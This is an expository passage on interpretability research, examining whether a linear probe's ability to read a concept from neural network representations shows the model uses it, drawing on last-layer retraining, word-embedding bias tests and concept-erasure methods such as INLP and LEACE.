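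Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors. These were GloVe vectors, which an earlier algorithm had derived from the words that occur together in a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. This accuracy was still above chance, and it did not depend on whether tense was useful. With random starting vectors, the probe scored 63.07% when tense had been constant and 63.75% when it had varied.

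The same paper includes an artificial task where the irrelevant property was pure noise. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a third letter at a random position in half of the strings, regardless of the answer. A probe could tell which strings contained the third letter considerably more often than chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the main task just as well but retained less of this information, so spare capacity probably explains part of why networks encode information they don't need.

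These experiments show clearly that a high probe score does not mean that the network's task required the property. They are weaker evidence that the network's output does not depend on the property. Training only on past-tense sentences doesn't push a network either to use tense or to ignore it, so its answers might change if it were given the present tense. The researchers did not test this by intervening on the vectors. Tense was also not perfectly constant, since the automatic rules for labelling it agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time. And the two columns may match closely partly because training on the full collection did little to encourage the networks to learn tense.

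### Changing the readout and keeping the vectors

Readouts A and B have a counterpart in real image classifiers. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. A classifier trained on these images does well on average but badly on birds whose background doesn't match, and researchers had often blamed this on poor representations.

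Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested that explanation by replacing only the last linear layer of a trained classifier, which left its representations unchanged. They trained the new layer on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They did the same for three other datasets with a misleading feature. The table gives accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier did worst, with average accuracy in brackets.

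| Task | Misleading feature | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Changing the last layer does not change the vector that enters it for a given photograph. The kind of bird and the kind of background could both already be read from that vector, but only the new last layer gave the bird more influence than the background on the model's output.

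The original readout still relied on the bird when the background gave no clue to the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a classifier on images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey.

In a more extreme example, the top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed one of two classes that were harder to tell apart, such as coats and dresses. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network's accuracy fell to 0% on the worst group of test images where they disagreed, so its answers for that group always followed the top half. A new linear readout could still recover the class in the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed clothes or other digits, but not when it showed cars and trucks.

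*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether training methods designed to prevent such failures produce better vectors. The best-known method, group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group is currently doing worst. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. With a retrained last layer, group DRO reached 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%, so almost all of group DRO's advantage had come from the last layer. A network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, reached 88.2% with a new last layer. The separation between the two kinds of bird was therefore mostly there before any training on Waterbirds, much as tense was already in the GloVe vectors.

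Why does training give the background so much weight when the bird is the better guide? Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with artificial data. Let s be the bird and c the background, each +1 or −1, let them agree 90% of the time, and let the network output ps + qc. In their analysis, the average loss is proportional to

0.9 × log(1 + e^−(p+q)) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^−(p−q)).

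Before the network learns to recognise the bird, p is 0 and the best value of q is log 9 ≈ 2.2. The network can then already classify most images from the background, so the training signal for the bird is only 36% as strong as it would be without the correlation. If p grows to 3, the best q falls to about 1.2, and it stays above 1 however large p becomes. Training of this kind therefore tends to leave some weight on a correlated feature. A network like y = 2s, which gives a correlated c no weight, is possible but not the expected result.

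In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues found that largely separate sets of neurons carried the two features, and that retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights from the neurons for the misleading feature. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the method gives no improvement when the groups are as unbalanced in the new data as in the original training data. A new last layer uses the bird because the background is less useful in the data it is trained on.

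### Recent vision-language models

The same pattern occurs in current models that answer questions about images, in which a language model writes the answer using the output of an image encoder. In *Sophon* (2026), linear probes on five image encoders identified spatial direction with 83–85% accuracy, but the question-answering models did no better than chance. The information was also readable inside the language model. Further training could remove the failure, and the improvement did not come from the encoder.

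*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines counting questions about images that contradict a familiar fact, so that the usual number is wrong. In 49.8% of the cases where a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gave the usual number, a probe at an earlier layer had assigned the correct number more than 50% probability. The figure was 62.5% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed part of the count themselves, although their only input was a single vector.

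The evidence in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) is harder to interpret. The paper examines 83 examples in which altering the image hardly affected a model's answer. Linear probes on the image encoders of six models distinguished altered images from originals with an accuracy of 0.72–0.79. The paper subtracts the share of answers that changed from this accuracy, and reports a gap of 0.66–0.71 for every model. But random guessing would presumably score about 0.5, so most of that gap would remain even if the encoders' outputs contained no information about the alterations. A probe can also detect that an image was altered without the encoder's output containing the information that should change the answer. The more persuasive finding is that the same language models did respond to altered images in other examples, so they were not generally insensitive to the encoder's output.

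### Does training remove what the output does not need?

The strongest reason to take separation seriously is that an encoder and its readout normally train together. Most training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and training restores only the weights that help reduce the loss. If moving an embedding along some direction v does not change the loss, the weights that write along v keep shrinking. After t steps they have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηγ)^t, where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1, about 5% of their original size remains after 100,000 steps.

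Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, develop this idea into a general hypothesis. Let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to h. They propose that training makes the average of hhᵀ proportional to the average of ggᵀ, so that the vectors vary most along the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. If this held exactly, the loss would respond to every direction along which the vectors vary, including any that separates two concepts, and the two-readouts argument would have little practical importance. Ziyin and colleagues prove the relation for layers whose weights have settled, under some simplifying assumptions, but consider it highly unlikely to hold perfectly in every layer. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) discusses the neural feature ansatz, a related conjecture that a layer's weights respond most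 strongly to the input directions that most affect the output.

Whether unused structure disappears depends on what training penalises. In the two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues, training for robustness to noise in the weights removes it, but training for good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not. An unused unit has no effect on the output if its outgoing weights are exactly zero, but random noise in those weights would let its activity through. The expected loss therefore grows with the total size of the hidden vectors, and the best solution contains no unused structure.

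*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes a similar result in a simulation where a network learned to output the values of several hidden variables. When training penalised large readout weights, the network's vectors came to vary mainly along those variables, because a small variation would have needed a large weight to affect the output. Without the penalty, the network output the variables equally well, but much of the variation in its vectors was unrelated to them.

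Another version of the reply is based on the architecture. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that attention and the final output step apply linear maps to the residual stream, and prove that any feature these maps pass on must lie in a fixed set of directions. To test the importance of the linear step, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and gave it a nonlinear readout instead. The network got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same vectors got only about 20%. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. This is good evidence that a concept must be linearly readable if a linear readout uses it, but it does not follow that a readout uses everything that is linearly readable.

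Measurements suggest that training only partly suppresses unused features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of a large letter made up of many copies of a small one. A linear decoder could identify either letter from one layer of an untrained network more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing. Training the network to name one of the letters made that letter easier to decode and the other harder, though the other could still be decoded above chance. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender became harder to decode in many of the networks they trained to recognise blond hair, but they found no consistent trend for the backgrounds in Waterbirds. An increase in how well a concept can be decoded during training is therefore better evidence that the model uses it than the fact that it can be decoded at the end.

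Separability is stronger evidence that a model's output depends on a concept when fewer unused concepts are separable. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of used concepts and 80% of unused ones are separable. If we start with even odds that the model uses a concept, finding that it is separable raises the probability to only 54%. If training removed most unused structure, so that only 20% of unused concepts were separable, the same finding would raise it to 83%.

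We can probably be more confident that a model's behaviour depends on a prominent feature than on an obscure one. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that the simple linear features that are easiest to find do play an important causal role in behaviour, but that other, hard-to-detect features may also influence it. Hermann and Lampinen had earlier found an example in which a network trained to report both an easy feature and a hard one had vectors very similar to those of a network trained to report only the easy one.

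A language model's training text covers almost every subject, so nearly any common concept helps to predict some word somewhere, and weight decay will not remove it. For example, the distinction between fruits and tools may persist because it helps to complete sentences about kitchens and workshops. It will then also be separable when someone asks how many letters are in "pear", although the answer does not depend on it.

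## Do associations between word sets predict what an application does?

Research on social bias offers the most extensive tests of whether the arrangement of word vectors predicts behaviour. If the vectors for "engineer" and "he" are close together, and so are those for "nurse" and "she", a program that uses these vectors to sort job applicants might favour men for engineering posts. Researchers call the pattern in the vectors intrinsic bias, and the unequal treatment application bias or extrinsic bias. For years, many tried to make applications fairer by editing the vectors, on the largely untested assumption that the two kinds of bias rise and fall together.

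### The Word Embedding Association Test

The standard measure of intrinsic bias comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on a psychological test that infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. Each target word w gets a score, its mean cosine similarity to the words in A minus its mean cosine similarity to the words in B:

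s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The effect size then compares the two target lists:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words).

For example, take two fruits and two tools as targets, with kitchen words and workshop words as attributes, and suppose the cosines are as follows:

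| | kitchen | bowl | workshop | toolbox | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| pear | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| hammer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| saw | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The mean score is 0.2 for the fruits and −0.3 for the tools, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.269. The effect size is therefore 0.5/0.269 ≈ 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. The significance test divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the real one. None of the six divisions here gives a larger difference, but a division chosen at random would have the largest difference one time in six. With eight words in each target list there are 12,870 divisions, so the test can be much more convincing.

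Caliskan and colleagues tested GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. In a variant of the test, the association of 50 occupations with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs. The vectors reflect both facts and stereotypes in the text.

But WEAT, like the earlier measures, measures separation along a direction and doesn't include the readout. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product after each is scaled to length 1, so s(w, A, B) is the dot product of the scaled w with the difference between the averages of the scaled A and B vectors. The effect size is also relative to the spread of the scores. If all four scores in the example were 100 times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.86, but the scores would have little effect on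 a program that used them.

Caliskan and colleagues describe one application whose bias follows from the associations. It rates a film review by scoring each word's association with positive and negative words and adding up the scores. European-American names have more positive associations than African-American names in these vectors, so changing an actor's name changes the rating. They call this program a straw man. Most real applications train a network on top of the vectors, and that network may not use the association.

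### Removing the gender direction

If gender bias is a projection on one direction, the obvious remedy is to remove that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this in 2016. They found a direction g of length 1 from pairs such as "he" and "she", and replaced the vector w of each word that should be neutral with

w − (w · g)g.

They also made the neutral words equally close to both members of each gendered pair. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained new GloVe vectors that held most of the gender information in the last number, which users could drop.

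Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that both methods left much of the structure in place. They took the 500 words with the strongest male projection in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female projection, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a clustering algorithm, without labels, to divide the 1,000 words into two groups. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others.

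| Method | Clusters that match original gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Gender in the last number | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

This is because removing g barely changes how similar neutral words are to one another. For two words w and v, the dot product falls by (w · g)(v · g). If each word has a projection of 0.2 on g, the fall is only 0.04. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". WEAT also detected this when Gonen and Goldberg used male and female names in place of words such as "he" and "she", and all three standard gender tests still gave significant results for both methods.

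"Intrinsic" means geometry here, and Gonen and Goldberg tested no application. They argue that a program trained on biased hiring data could still learn to prefer men from the remaining structure. This is plausible, but it concerns new readouts and not existing ones. (Later erasure methods remove everything a linear probe could use, and not just one direction.)

### Hundreds of applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption directly by training hundreds of models. They too used "intrinsic" to mean geometry, which they measured with WEAT. (Their formula has a maximum where the original has a mean, but they describe a difference in means, so this is probably a misprint. In the example above, a maximum would change the score of "hammer" from −0.2 to −0.3.)

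They made word vectors with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText. They then raised or lowered the vectors' bias, either by changing the training text, for example by removing some of the sentences that paired "she" with "housekeeper", or by editing the finished vectors to push such pairs apart or pull them together. For each version, they froze the vectors, trained an application on them, and compared the WEAT effect size with the application's bias.

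One application was coreference resolution, working out who a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", a biased system may wrongly link "she" to the secretary. The researchers used the WinoBias test set to measure how much better the system did on sentences that matched occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them. The other application was hate-speech detection in English and Spanish tweets, where they compared performance on tweets about different groups. They measured precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

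| Application | Correlation with word2vec | Correlation with fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Moderate and positive | None |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | None | Negative for precision |
| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, but only after changes to the training text |

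No correlation held across all conditions. English hate speech showed no overall correlation, but for recall the correlation was positive when the researchers edited the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text.

Coreference with word2vec was the exception: the correlation was significant for both precision and recall. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected coreference to give the clearest result, because WinoBias and the WEAT lists both concern careers. They suggest that fastText behaved differently because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so a change to one word affects many others that share its fragments, as "childish" does with "child".

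The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer data points and the bias was harder to vary. The researchers also had to write new word lists for the Spanish WEAT, because nearly all the science and art nouns in an existing version were grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors.

The experiment shows that a WEAT score poorly predicts the bias of an application trained later. It does not test whether a fixed network depends on the association, because each edited set of vectors got a newly trained readout, which could compensate for the edit or use other information. It also does not show that the applications ignored gender, since their precision on English hate speech differed between tweets about men and tweets about women. Precision was 10 points higher for tweets about men with unedited fastText vectors, and 4 points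 lower with word2vec.

### Matching the words to the application

A test of whether mathematics words are closer to "he" than to "she" may not predict how a program treats physicians and secretaries. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) therefore repeated the English experiments with words from each application's own data. "Intrinsic" again refers to the geometry of the vectors. For coreference, the target words were the stereotypically male and female occupations in WinoBias, and the attribute words were "he", "him", "she" and "her". The study generated 45 sets of vectors with varying degrees of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and application bias over both embedding algorithms.

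| Application | Words from the application's data | Standard WEAT words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, this is a convincing reply. The correlation is strong for fastText too, so fragments of spelling cannot be the main reason for the earlier failure. But Katô and Miyao changed both the words they used to measure bias and the words they used to make the vectors more or less biased. When they measured bias with the WinoBias occupations, they had edited the vectors using an expanded list of those occupations. When they measured it with the standard WEAT words, they had edited the vectors using lists of career, family, science and art words. The result shows that moving occupations such as "secretary" relative to "he" and "she"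 changes both the WEAT score and what a coreference system trained on the vectors does. It is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank vectors that had not been edited in this way. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the system's combined score for precision and recall differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

Matching the words did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet containing a hateful word is not necessarily hate speech. A coreference system has to link an occupation to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a hate-speech detector has to evaluate a combination of words.

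### Retraining the classifier

WEAT might also be the wrong measure of what the vectors contain. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) compared CEAT, a version of WEAT for words in context, with a probe for gender. Both measure geometry in a broad sense, but the probe can use any information it can learn to extract from the vectors. They scored the probe by compression, which measures how much it shortens the encoding of the gender labels. Higher compression means that gender is easier to extract from the vectors.

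One study trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and tried several changes to the training data to reduce bias. To measure application bias, it calculated how much more often the model correctly identified women than men in each occupation, and correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. It then trained a new classification layer on the model's existing vectors.

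| Training data | Compression | CEAT | Application bias | Application bias with new classification layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, by leaving out examples | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers, by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

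Leaving out examples more than halved the application bias but hardly changed how easily a probe could read gender. Training a new classification layer then restored most of the bias, much as a new last layer changed which feature the bird classifiers relied on. Orgad and colleagues conclude that if gender is still readable, a reduction in bias may be superficial. That seems right, but the probe result indicated a risk for other classifiers and did not show that the current classifier's bias had fallen. On a different measure, whether a predicted occupation is equally reliable for men and women, most of the improvement survived retraining.

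Compression distinguished the models better than CEAT, which was nearly the same for three of the four. It also tracked application bias well in coreference. Adding training examples in which female entities replaced male ones reduced compression from 1.98 to 1.50, and the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 to 2.30 points. The absolute values are harder to interpret, because compression for the biographies was higher in a RoBERTa with random weights (5.61) than in the model trained on the original data. The untrained network presumably preserves words such as "he" and "she" well enough for a probe to find them.

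### Language models' own preferences

In work on large language models, "intrinsic bias" often no longer refers to the geometry of the embedding space. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), for instance, uses prompts to create a stand-in for the model's internal representations. But the preferences a prompt elicits are outputs. If they predict an application's decisions, then one behaviour predicts another, but this doesn't show how the vectors are arranged or whether the decisions depend on that arrangement.

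Preferences of this kind can carry over almost completely to an application. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on the WinoBias sentences. The intrinsic measure was which occupation a model gave the higher probability as the next words. The application was a multiple-choice question about the same sentence, with or without worked examples. On both measures, each of 40 occupations was scored by how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The intrinsic and application scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

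Sivakumar and colleagues used the same score on both sides of the comparison. Earlier studies may have failed to find a correlation because their measures did not match. But the sentences, the occupations and the model's weights were also the same, so the agreement is not very surprising. A correlation also does not measure the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the model answered the multiple-choice question without examples. On questions about other social groups, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but in some cases as low as 0.42 for nationality. The researchers make no causal claim.

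Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, went further and changed the preferences. Their intrinsic measure is the difference between the probabilities a model gives to "women" and "men" when it is asked, for example, who often has difficulty paying back a loan. They retrained three models to make the two answers about equally likely while keeping the models' general language ability. The gap in Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.560 to 0.059. They then trained the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from descriptions that included each person's sex.

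Gender disparities were smaller in 23 of 27 comparisons with models that skipped the first round of training, but most of the changes were small. The difference between the shares of men and women that Llama classified as high earners fell from 0.308 to 0.303, although the gap in its preferences had shrunk by almost 90%. On the credit data, two of Llama's three disparities roughly doubled. These comparisons are better evidence of an effect than a correlation would be, but the method changes all of a model's weights, so the balanced preferences may not be the only cause of the changes in disparities.

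Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found that surnames had almost no effect on models' decisions. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which people associate with the upper class. Its intrinsic measure was the associations that models stated when asked: eight models divided 100 probability points among levels of social status, given only a surname. The same models also scored matched applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, in which only the name differed.

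Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, by up to 62.1 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. But in five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect on application scores was practically zero, based on a limit of 0.1 standard deviations that Abdullah X had set in advance. The other three models showed no large advantage for elite names in these scores.

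Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.201. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation is almost uninformative. A correlation would also be hard to detect because nearly all the effects on decisions are close to zero. The results for individual models are more persuasive, because they show that a model can express a very strong association that has almost no effect on its decisions.

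The results may differ from those of *Bias after Prompting* because the models had different amounts of other evidence, and a stereotype probably has most influence when a model has little other evidence to use. Each of Abdullah X's applications contained four kinds of relevant information, while half of the WinoBias sentences give no grammatical clue to the right answer. In Llama 3 70B, Sivakumar and colleagues measured an intrinsic bias of 38.4% on those ambiguous sentences and 5.6% on the others.

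### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Researchers have continued to use tests based on geometry alongside this work, and artificial test material may explain some of these tests' poor record. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that linear probes separated counterfactual pairs, in which only the mention of a group changes, with a perfect AUC of 1.0. On realistic text, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.75, and guessing gives 0.5. Intrinsic tests usually use artificial material like these pairs, while applications must handle realistic text.

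A strong association may also reflect how capable a model is. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues applied 26 WEAT-style tests to 131 versions of CLIP, a type of model that represents images and text in one space (*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, 2025). In the title, "intrinsic bias" refers to bias measured in the embedding geometry, and "downstream performance" refers to accuracy on image tasks, not biased behaviour. More accurate models associated musical instruments more strongly with pleasant things, and weapons with unpleasant ones (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation for the equivalent test with flowers and insects was 0.56.

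One way to allow for such differences is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did this with Mistral, Llama and Gemma models in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. Their intrinsic measure is the geometry of the last layer. Further training can rearrange the whole space, so they describe each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences, which can be compared between versions. They then measure whether sentences about a social group have moved towards positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", or towards negative ones.

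They trained each model separately on harmful and harmless examples, then blended the resulting weights in different proportions to get seven versions. The table gives the correlation between movement in the representations and change in the model's outputs. The expected correlation is negative, meaning that outputs became worse as groups moved towards the negative sentences.

| Change in outputs | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
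|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.37 |
| Agreement with stereotypes | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.34 |
| Toxic text | −0.19 | −0.62 | −0.31 |

The correlation was significant in 15 of 18 settings, some of which used a form of training that adjusts far fewer weights. The anchor sentences made a difference. For harmful replies, the new measure had an AUC of 0.96 for identifying the Llama versions whose bias had increased, compared with 0.78 for a sentence version of WEAT.

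These results show that geometry can track behaviour closely, at least among versions of one model, but the relationship is less specific than the table suggests. Jeliński and colleagues also trained 21 Llama models separately, with between 0% and 100% harmful examples. The measure's correlation with agreement with stereotypes was −0.87, but both the representations and the agreement changed in a single step between 0% and 10%. The measure therefore detects harmful training but does not reliably identify how much there was or which groups it affected. Some of the change may also reflect a difference in how often the models refuse to answer.

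Harmful training could change the representations and the outputs through separate mechanisms, and the two changes would still be correlated. Jeliński and colleagues leave open whether the change in representations causes the change in outputs. Settling this would require an intervention that reverses the movement of the representations inside a trained model.

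## What happens to the output when the concept is erased?

If a language model uses parts of speech to predict words, removing information about them from its vectors should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a procedure for testing this in *Amnesic Probing* and tried it on BERT. A probe could identify where phrases end from the vectors, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing parts of speech ruined most of its predictions, although a 2025 repeat of the experiment suggests that the removal method caused most of this damage.

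### Amnesic probing

BERT predicts the word at a given position from the words on both sides. In the main experiment the word itself was also visible, so BERT was right 94% of the time, presumably by copying in most cases. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from BERT's last-layer vectors. If the probe does no better than guessing, there is nothing to erase.
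2. Change the vectors until no linear probe can read the property.
3. Let BERT finish its prediction from the changed vectors, and count how often it is still right.
4. Remove the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.
5. Attach the true label to each erased vector and train the output step to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

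Elazar and colleagues erased the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe and projects the probe's direction out of every vector, using the same formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for the gender direction. That probe then gives every word the same score. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so INLP repeats both steps until a new probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. A probe for 45 part-of-speech tags has 45 directions, so each round removes up to 45 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors.

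The table gives the results for six properties. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
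| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Type of name | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Phrase ends are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read but the model apparently doesn't use. The probe was right 83.09% of the time, compared with 58.51% for guessing, but erasing the property slightly improved word prediction. Erasing the fine part-of-speech tags reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, while erasing random directions reduced it to 56.47%.

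The result for phrase ends applies to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information, and Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged output never proves that information is unused, because a model may have another copy of it or another route to the same output. The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, erasing phrase ends reduced accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while erasing random directions reduced it to 57.27%. BERT may therefore depend slightly on phrase ends when it can't copy the word from the input.

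The words BERT got wrong make the evidence on parts of speech more convincing. When the word was hidden from BERT, erasing the 12 coarse tags reduced accuracy from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners, but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". Erasing random directions instead had little effect on determiners and reduced accuracy on conjunctions by about five points. General damage to the vectors would probably not have affected grammatical words so selectively.

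### Is a more readable property more important?

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe read a property and how much erasing that property hurt word prediction (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). But this estimate is based on only six properties, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.8. The comparison also mixes erasures of 22 directions with erasures of 738. If we subtract the damage done by erasing random directions from each result in the same table, the rank correlation is 0.58, which is also indistinguishable from zero with six properties.

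*Probing via Prompting* reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, and again the evidence is weaker than it first appears. For each of five properties, the researchers removed the 96 attention heads (out of 144) most useful for reading it. Part of speech was the easiest property to read, but removing the heads for types of names did the most damage. Across all five properties, the rankings by ease of reading and by damage agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Removing 96 random heads raised the model's loss by 3.52, compared with 3.62 to 4.22 for the selected heads, so most of the damage had little to do with the properties.

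Individual exceptions, such as phrase ends, are the better argument against inferring from a probe that a model uses a concept, because neither experiment shows that probe accuracy is useless as a guide to importance.

### Erasing a concept with fewer directions

INLP removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase the fine part-of-speech tags, and probably not all of them concerned part of speech. INLP can also remove too little. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes could still predict whether a model's answer was correct after 32 rounds of INLP, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75 in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

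*LEACE* (2023) derives the exact condition that a linear eraser has to meet. Suppose the eraser turns each vector h into Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. Let Z be the label, 1 for fruits and 0 for tools, and let Σ be the covariance of h and Z, which records how each number in h varies with the label. The covariance after erasure is PΣ, and no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if

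PΣ = 0.

With two classes, Σ points along the mean difference, so the condition means that the erased fruits and the erased tools have the same average vector. Any linear probe then gives both classes the same average score. Under the usual loss functions, which are convex, a score that varies around its average does no better than the average itself, so the best probe is a constant. (A nonlinear probe may still find the concept.)

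Mean projection meets this condition in a single step. For each class, it finds the direction from the average of all other vectors to the average of the class's vectors. It then projects out all of these directions together. With 45 tags, it removes at most 45 dimensions.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets the condition while changing the vectors as little as possible, as measured by the average squared change. Its formula is

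r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − m),

where m is the average vector. The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, Q keeps only the part along WΣ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. What remains is the part of h that accounts for its linear relationship with the label, and LEACE subtracts it.

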